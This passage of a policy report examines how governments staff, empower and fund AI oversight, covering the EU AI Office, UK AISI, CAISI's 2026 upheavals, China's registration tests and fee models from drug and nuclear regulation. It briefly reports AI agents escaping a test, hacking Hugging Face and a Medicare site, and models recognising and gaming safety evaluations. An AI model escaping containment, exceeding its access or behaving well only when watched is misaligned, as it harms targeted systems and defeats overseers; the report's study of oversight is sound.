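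Urgent reports also arrive at night and at weekends. Always having one person on duty takes at least five people working 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A regulator could instead share a cybersecurity agency's duty desk, as long as the desk's staff know which AI incidents to pass on. OpenAI's email described a technical weakness in a server. A reporting form with a question about whether an AI agent had acted without instructions might have brought the incident to senior officials sooner.

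### Rules that require tests nobody can yet perform

*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and colleagues, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. It found that governments were planning measures for which the tools did not exist, and called for more research on those tools and more technical experts in government. In October 2024, UK AISI itself described model testing as "a new and rapidly evolving science".

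Tests of what models can do have improved since then. UK AISI has published free software for running them, and evaluators now know more about how the token limit affects results. Tests of whether a model is hiding something have been harder to keep effective, because models have become better at recognising them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents could all become less reliable.

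Legal requirements have meanwhile become more demanding. Apollo Research notes that the EU's code of practice requires rigorous tests and methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. The code also requires companies to leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Even a company that uses the best available method may not know whether its model behaved well only because it detected the test.

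Governments could delay such rules until the science is ready. The history of medicines suggests they should not wait, since drug trials improved after the law began to require better evidence. But when the law changed in 1962, researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial, and companies were forced to do what the best scientists could already do. Nobody yet has an equally trusted way to show that a capable model is not concealing something. If a law demands this proof anyway, companies may produce impressive documents that don't provide it, and a regulator short of experts may accept them.

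The code's reference to the "state of the art" avoids fixing today's methods in law, but someone has to decide each year which methods qualify. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to include white-box access in the definition. The AI Office would then need researchers who can tell when a method is outdated.

UK AISI has also worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause the harm in question, but developers can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks once a model can complete a simulated one. They then have to show that their safeguards will work, which is harder. If the evidence is inconclusive, a law could require, for example, release to fewer customers with closer monitoring, so that developers cannot proceed as if the system had passed.

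## Who holds the powers, and how the work is divided

Evidence that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody has the power to act on it, and in most countries the people who test AI models lack that power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. It calls them "middle powers" because they have some influence over how people use frontier models but are not home to any frontier developer. The study therefore leaves out the United States and China.

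A study of twenty jurisdictions identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. It classed nine as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them, including UK AISI, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI. In ten, this was a national institute without enforcement powers, and in the EU it was the AI Office.

Older bodies hold most of the enforcement powers. Governments had created 31 of the 144 bodies specifically for AI, and only four of these could enforce rules: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Of the 113 older bodies, which include ministries, financial regulators and data protection authorities, about 65 could enforce rules.

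Five researchers collected the material between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They searched government websites, official gazettes and databases of laws, and read the original documents instead of summaries. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and extracted 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. When a full search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded that too. They used an AI model to help code about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

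The study covers powers on paper, so a body with strong powers and two employees looks the same as one with 200. It leaves out defence and national security, and it misses any body the documents do not name. Part of its framework also comes from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

Informal influence is hard to see. A Japanese expert said that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, although it has no legal force. An institute that cannot penalise anyone may also pass its findings to a regulator that can. The clearest gap is in the law. Of 136 provisions on testing AI, only six were binding, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, required developers to have their models tested.

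### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate companies, give them orders or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office.

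| Power | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle the matter or a serious risk needs investigating | None |
| Access | Require a connection to the model and, if necessary, its source code | None under the new powers |
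| Corrective measures | Order a company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. On 31 July, Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Makers of the most capable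 models had to answer extra questions about how they manage serious risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk writes that in November the office asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

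After four months, the Commission had thus used only the first of its powers. That is not necessarily slow, because it needs evidence that will stand up in court before it restricts a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". But nobody can yet tell whether the AI Office's staff, 71 of whom work on enforcement, could take a case from an evaluation to an order that survives an appeal.

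The power to demand access already matters, even if the office has not formally used it. According to Stan, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed. A company can now be fined for ignoring a request or blocking an evaluation, whether or not its model is dangerous.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to 15 percent of it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, but losing access to the European market might hurt it more. If it earned a fifth of its revenue there, a three-month suspension would cost it €1 billion in sales.

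In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the uncertainty over whether the AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over such incidents.

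The Commission can reply that makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, as the Act's preamble states. The exemption also gives less protection to a company that is testing a model it already sells. But if the courts accepted the lawyers' reading, the AI Office could do little about accidents inside AI companies until a model reached customers.

The duty to report incidents is also unclear, because the Act does not fully settle how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Commission could clarify the threshold by publishing examples, which would take far less time than a court case.

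### Voluntary testing and compulsory registration

UK AISI and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department test only the models that developers agree to give them. The US government can still restrict a model by other means. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

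The United States therefore has expertise and power in the same department, but no AI law connects them. Congress did not write export law to set safety tests for AI models, so a company cannot look up what it must prove. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. However, it is fast, and the EU's procedure may be slower.

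Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, runs the system and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

In 2024, Chinese officials issued a technical standard for carrying out the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. Officials can then run their own tests before they register the service.

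China's registration rules give the regulator a list of services and a chance to object before the public can use them, without relying on companies' goodwill. The system shows that a government can check hundreds of services before release. It is weaker evidence that such checks find dangerous abilities, because the standard mainly concerns what a model writes, and a model could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still be able to break into a computer network. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site. Registration also serves political censorship, which other governments would have to leave out if they adopted the procedure.

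### What each tool requires of a regulator

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues compared four ways of regulating AI: disclosure, where companies must publish or hand over information; registration, where they must tell the government what they offer; licensing, where they need permission; and auditing, where somebody checks their claims. The table applies their analysis to a regulator's staff and equipment.

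| Tool | What the regulator must be able to do | What happens if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Decide which facts matter and check whether they are true | Companies publish long documents that nobody verifies |
| Registration | Define which models count, keep the list up to date and find companies that fail to register | The list omits the models that matter most |
| Licensing | Run or judge tests, set a pass mark, decide quickly and defend refusals in court | The regulator approves everything or causes long delays |
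| Auditing | Set standards for audits, secure access and check the auditors | Companies choose auditors who are easy to satisfy |

Even registration needs technical judgment. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two other conditions, according to Schwab and colleagues. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. As training methods improve, a new model below both thresholds may be as capable as one above them was a year earlier, so somebody has to keep revising the definition.

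Guha and colleagues warned against hurrying into heavy regulation. The proposals they studied were often meant to deliver safety, fairness, privacy and competition all at once, although these aims can conflict. Strict licensing, for example, might keep out dangerous models but also small companies that cannot afford to apply. The researchers also noted that experts had not agreed on how to measure many of the qualities regulators would have to judge, or on which part of government should judge them.

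This is a strong argument against licensing every AI product, but it supports starting with registration and disclosure. These tools require less of a regulator at first, and they provide information it needs to use the other tools. For example, the AI Office could hardly have sent its August requests without knowing which companies made general-purpose models.

### One agency, many regulators or a shared pool of experts

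A government could give all AI oversight to one new agency, leave it to existing regulators in each sector, or let those regulators keep their powers while sharing a central team of experts.

Existing regulators can act quickly because companies already answer to them. Schwab and colleagues found five sets of guidance on AI for financial companies. None was a law, but 15 of their 21 provisions came from regulators that could enforce their advice. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection and may put its licence at risk.

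But a financial regulator can supervise only financial companies, which usually excludes the developer whose model they all use. Its reporting rules also predate modern AI, so a bank may not have to report a model failure that doesn't cause a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment. If the same fault appears in a bank, a hospital and a power company, three regulators may each see one odd case. Schwab and colleagues found no organisation in any of the twenty jurisdictions that was responsible for combining such reports across models and companies.

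Britain has considered the third option for longer than most countries. For *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (2022), written for the government's Office for AI, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues interviewed staff at large and small British regulators. Many regulators were at an early stage, and they faced similar obstacles: too little knowledge and money, weak coordination, and difficulty attracting and keeping specialists. Existing groups in which regulators worked together included only some of them and lacked secure funding.

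The researchers proposed a common hub that would train staff, map risks, build shared tools and lend people to regulators. Joining would be voluntary, and the hub would belong to a politically independent centre of expertise in AI. Their own employer, the Alan Turing Institute, fitted that description, so it had an interest in the result. Interviews are also better evidence of what regulators feel they lack than of whether a hub would supply it. But the shortages the regulators described match those that later appeared in other countries.

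The British government adopted parts of this idea. In 2023 it chose to rely on existing regulators, with a central team in the technology ministry to watch for risks and gaps. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills. Split evenly between a dozen regulators, that would have been a one-off payment of about £830,000 each. A committee of MPs called the sum clearly insufficient. Four regulators also ran a joint advice service from April 2024, but it helped companies with new products and did not lend experts to other regulators. Britain's largest pool of AI testers is now at UK AISI, which concentrates on frontier models.

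A shared pool of testers can save a lot of scarce staff. Suppose ten regulators each need a four-person testing team for eight weeks a year. If each hires its own team, they need 40 people, who spend most of the year on other work. Together, the regulators need 80 weeks of a team's time, which two teams working 44 weeks a year could just about provide. Three teams, or 12 people, would leave some slack.

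The saving from pooling experts depends on the regulators needing help at different times. When a model such as Mythos appears, all ten may want the same experts in the same week. Pooling still helps if they all need the same test, such as one of the model's hacking skills, because one team can run it and share the results. It helps less if each needs a different test, such as how the model behaves in a hospital or on a trading floor. Each regulator therefore needs a few people of its own who know what to ask the pool and can judge what the answers mean for its industry.

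### The case for a new American agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for digital technology. They argue that the US government has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other industries, much as programmers create later problems by patching old software. AI companies rely on data from the web, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, most of which Congress never properly regulated. The new agency would therefore enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as on safety testing.

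Many technology executives prefer lighter oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

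Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and because it enforces laws that Congress passed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers well even with this support. A similar body for AI would have no such agency to supervise it unless Congress created one, so the government would still need its own capacity to oversee AI.

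The breadth of the proposed agency is a more serious weakness. Guha and colleagues warned that safety, competition and privacy can conflict. An agency trying to help small AI companies compete might hesitate to impose expensive tests on them. The agency would also have to hire three kinds of specialists at once. And a bill that changed the rules for data, app stores and AI together would have more opponents than one about frontier models alone. Ramzanali and Lenhart could answer that a narrow agency would let the underlying problems grow. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to delay testing dangerous models until Congress has settled those problems.

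Oversight work can be divided according to where a risk originates. If a model can help anyone attack a computer network, one central body should examine it, because several regulators would otherwise repeat the same difficult work. If a hospital uses a safe model badly, the medical regulator is better placed to notice and knows what treatment the patients should have received. The central body needs its own power to demand access and order changes. Without that power, it could only advise sector regulators, which may have no authority over the company that made the model.

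### The EU's national authorities

The EU has roughly this structure, with a central AI Office and national authorities in charge of most AI products. The AI Office also develops testing tools and supports the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. It could therefore become their shared pool of experts if it had spare staff.

For the rules on banned practices and on telling people when they are dealing with AI, the AI Office covers systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems, and a separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission.

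Suppose a small Portuguese company builds a sales agent on an OpenAI model, and the agent exploits confused elderly customers. The Portuguese authority would investigate the agent, but only the AI Office could investigate the model, and each body may need evidence that the other holds. If OpenAI sold the agent itself, the AI Office would handle both. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents make it harder to tell who is responsible and could delay action. They also doubt that governments have the technical expertise to oversee agents.

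In June 2026, only nine of the 27 EU countries had clearly named all their authorities. According to CMS, governments have sent the Commission lists containing around 2,000 authorities, an average of 74 per country. Many are probably local or specialised offices that already check other products. If each authority hired one AI specialist, that would be about 14 times as many people as the AI Office employs.

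Countries have organised the work differently. Spain created a new AI agency, Germany's government picked the regulator of its telephone and energy networks as the main authority, and Ireland divided the task among many existing bodies. Comparing the three designs over the next few years could be useful, as long as the countries publish similar figures on staff and cases.

A list of names doesn't show how well the authorities are staffed, and there is little evidence on that. In July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, surveyed nine Irish bodies that were due to receive powers under the AI Act to protect fundamental rights. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources, and the government had told some of them to expect none, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). The bodies surveyed included the ombudsman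 for children, whose staff already had other work. The survey shows that the government assigned duties before it had decided how to pay for them. It doesn't show how well Ireland staffed its enforcement, because it is more than a year old and these bodies are not market surveillance authorities.

The EU has since given national authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, are now postponed to August 2028. The extra time will help only if governments use it to hire people. When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it reminded governments that this would depend on authorities having adequate resources.

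### What data protection law suggests about the EU's design

The EU has already tried dividing technology regulation among national authorities. Its data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. If a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base leads any investigation. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all had their main European bases in Ireland, so the data protection authority of a country of five million people became the lead supervisor of companies with hundreds of millions of European users.

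In 2014, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was not ready to oversee large technology companies. It had about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million. By 2024 it had more than 200 staff and about €28 million, but it had to serve the Irish public as well as investigate those companies. That year it received around 11,000 new cases from individuals and more than 7,700 reports of data breaches.

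In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98 percent of the major European cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland that year. In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported that it had concluded 588, or 61 percent, of the 969 cross-border complaints whose handling it had led since 2018.

The campaigners counted formal decisions in major cases, while the commission counted all cross-border complaints, including many that the two sides had settled. A regulator can therefore be good at resolving individual disputes but slow to decide the cases that would change how a company treats everyone.

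Helen Dixon, who led the commission until 2024, defended its pace by citing the size of the investigations and the need for procedures that would survive a court challenge. The commission could also point to the €3.5 billion in fines it had imposed by January 2025, out of €5.9 billion across Europe since the GDPR took effect, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

Other countries' authorities are partly responsible for that total. They can object to a draft decision, and a joint board settles the dispute. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but after the board intervened the fine was €225 million. Ireland had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board required one, which came to €1.2 billion, about a third of the Irish total. Companies have challenged many of the largest fines in court.

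The AI Act avoids part of this problem. Because the Commission supervises general-purpose models everywhere in the EU, a developer cannot choose its regulator by choosing where to base itself. National authorities can also act against most unsafe AI products in their own countries without waiting for a lead authority elsewhere. But the EU now depends on one office in Brussels to supervise every general-purpose model. If that office is slow, a national authority can ask it to act but cannot take over the case.

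More staff alone may not prevent this, since Ireland's commission still faced criticism after its budget had grown many times over. In 2025 the EU agreed that data protection authorities should normally finish cross-border investigations within 15 months, with up to a year more for the most complex ones. The AI Act sets no similar overall deadline for the AI Office. The European Commission could set one and publish how many cases it has open and how old they are, so that outsiders would not have to argue over whether 2 percent or 61 percent was the right figure.

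## Paying for oversight and keeping it independent

Ireland's government funds its Data Protection Commission and also collects a great deal of tax from the technology companies that the commission oversees. This can matter even if no minister gives an improper order, because an authority that must ask the same ministers for next year's budget has a reason not to upset them. An authority funded by fees has a similar reason not to upset the companies that pay those fees.

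### Four sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, every year | Work that lawmakers notice and few of them dislike |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry or parent ministry, usually at the next spending review | Long projects, but also keeping to a plan after the technology has changed |
| Fees from regulated companies | The legislature, when it renews the fees; companies, if they apply less often | Quick service to the companies that pay |
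| Attached foundation | Donors, whenever they choose | Projects that donors like |

A yearly appropriation keeps an overseer answerable to elected representatives but makes planning difficult. CAISI cannot safely promise a researcher a three-year project because Congress sets its budget one year at a time. UK AISI's budget plan runs to 2029/30, which makes such promises easier. But ministers set that plan, so a new government could change it without passing a law.

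In the United States, the proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The Institute for Progress recommends using it for fellowships and joint projects while Congress continues to pay for the core work. That limit is sensible. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after a review found that staff had sought funding from alcohol companies, which were to pay most of the cost through a similar foundation. An AI foundation would have the same problem if a developer paid for tests of its own models.

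CAISI's managers could also find money within NIST's existing budget. NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories and can reallocate roughly 70 percent of it, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute's $84 million proposal for the centre would use about 11 percent of that flexible money. Reallocating money would be quick, but other laboratories would lose funding, and the next managers could reverse the decision.

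### Drug-review fees in the United States

In the late 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years to approve a typical new drug. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made drug companies pay towards the review of their applications. The companies accepted the fees because the money would pay for more reviewers. The FDA could collect the fees only if Congress kept up its own spending on drug review, which protected the companies from paying for what taxpayers already funded.

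The law must be renewed every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications, and sends the agreement to Congress. Each year it adjusts the total it will collect in fees for inflation and workload, then calculates the individual fees. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies paid an annual fee of about $442,000 for each product on the market. The annual fees supply 80 percent of the total, so a year with few applications reduces the budget only slightly. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

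The drug review staff nearly doubled from about 1,300 in the first decade or so of fees. GAO found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

The fees also changed what the agency worked on. GAO found that the FDA's other programmes received a smaller share of its money and staff, partly because the agency had to maintain its spending on drug review. Until 2002 the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. Similarly, an AI testing fee that paid only for checks before release would not fund monitoring of models that became dangerous later, for example when a customer connected them to new tools.

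### Approvals just before the deadline

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for urgent drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for ordinary ones. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared the timing of approvals before and after the 1992 law, and found that decisions had begun to bunch up in the last weeks before the deadlines. They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at any other time.

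| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn. At the lower end of the interval, the rate would be 2.6 percent.

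The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken the longest to review. These drugs should have done worst if the pattern arose because drugs with worrying evidence take longer to review, and not because of the deadline.

Three FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors. When they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records, they found no statistically significant link. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues examined more kinds of safety problem and again found more of them among drugs approved just before a deadline. The bunching of decisions before deadlines is well established, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

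Companies wanted something in return for their fees, which led to the deadlines, and the deadlines caused this pressure. A government could charge AI companies without promising deadlines in return. Under the pre-1962 drug law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not respond in time. If a government does set deadlines for AI, a safer rule would keep the model off the market when the regulator misses one, and require the regulator to explain the delay publicly.

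### How the nuclear regulator charges

Since 1990, Congress has required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its budget from the nuclear industry, with some exceptions. The NRC charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor and bills applicants for the time staff spend on their cases, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. The money goes to the Treasury, and the NRC can spend only what Congress appropriates, so it still depends on Congress for its budget.

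When a regulator charges by the hour, a careful review is expensive for whoever proposes something new. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a question that takes five reviewers a month, or about 800 hours, costs the applicant about $254,000. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for companies developing advanced reactors, and the NRC set it at $148 an hour. An AI regulator that billed by the hour would also make review expensive for small developers, whose models might take as long to test as those of a company a hundred times larger.

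### What a levy on AI companies could raise

The EU already charges large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, and collected about €45 million in the first year. The law caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The same cap would work poorly for AI, because developers can lose money for years while their products reach hundreds of millions of people.

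The table shows what three other methods would raise in the United States. It assumes five frontier developers with combined AI revenue of $100 billion a year, half of it from American customers, and 20 new models a year that need full testing. These are round numbers chosen for the calculation.

| Method | Calculation | Raised per year |
|---|---|---|
| A charge per model, at the FDA's rate | 20 models × $4.7 million | $94 million |
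| A levy on sales, as heavy as the drug fees | 0.3% of $50 billion | $150 million |
| Full cost recovery, as at the NRC | The Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |

The 0.3 percent is the roughly $1.5 billion that the drug fees raise each year divided by the about $500 billion of annual American spending on prescription drugs after discounts. If AI sales were half as large as assumed, the same levy would raise $75 million, slightly less than the equipped centre needs, so raising enough money is not the main obstacle to a levy.

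Depending on a few payers is a more serious problem. Hundreds of companies pay the drug fees, but one AI developer with 40 percent of the market would supply $60 million of the $150 million. The law would require it to pay, but it could lobby for a smaller levy whenever the law came up for renewal. A charge per model would also let a company reduce the regulator's income by releasing fewer models or by calling a new one an update. A levy on sales avoids this, and Congress could set the rate by formula so that the regulator never has to negotiate it with the companies.

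### CAISSI's troubles in 2026

CAISSI depends on yearly appropriations and has no law of its own. In 2026 its leadership, its publications and its place in the government all changed within a few months.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then called CAISI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the administration ousted Burns after four days, and that many people blamed its hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account, which was that it chose Chris Fall instead before Burns had finished the joining process, and that it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Fall resigned in July after three months, as the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).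 The director of NIST then became acting head while keeping his own job.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects critical infrastructure to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. About a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026), which criticises the decision, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible.

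The halt was partial. In July NIST's website carried a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had requested that research in its own AI Action Plan.

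There is a good case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into power stations would help attackers. That risk doesn't explain why the centre would stop publishing results on Chinese propaganda, which wouldn't help attackers.

Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assessed frontier models and limited access to them (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model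 assessment*, 2026). A letter that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released the same day criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the change of leaders, the blocked reports and the removal of documents about testing agreements with companies.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November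 two former officials described a looser arrangement, telling the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

### Political control or political attention

Critics of the new arrangement fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Others thought being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

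British experience supports the second view. UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister and had £100 million. This helped it hire quickly and get meetings with the heads of AI companies. But a body that close to a leader is vulnerable when the leader's priorities change. In 2025, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside its administrator's office. An official has since said that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*).

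No public evidence shows that anyone has altered one of CAISI's findings, though outsiders would find it harder to notice with fewer published reports. A president may reasonably decide which dangers the centre should examine first, as with any other part of the government, but the scientists should determine the results. For example, the White House can order a test of a Chinese model within a week without also approving the text of the report.

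### Bills to put the centre into law

One secretary of commerce created the centre and another renamed it, so a future secretary could close it. Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved in June, would establish the centre in law and authorise funding until fiscal 2032. The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because the right number was unclear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the level of funding later.

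Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, earlier that month. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026). The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, which state governments and campaigners oppose. That unrelated dispute could block the centre's funding.

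In September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were busy with matters other than passing AI bills. The following month, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the White House to ensure CAISSI had the money, expertise and independent testing capacity it needed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Such requests show support in both parties, but they don't oblige the White House to act.

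### How Congress closed its own technology experts

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had most of the protections that CAISI lacks. Congress created it by law in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose its subjects and appointed its director to a six-year term. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and a budget of around $22 million. It published about 750 reports in total, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

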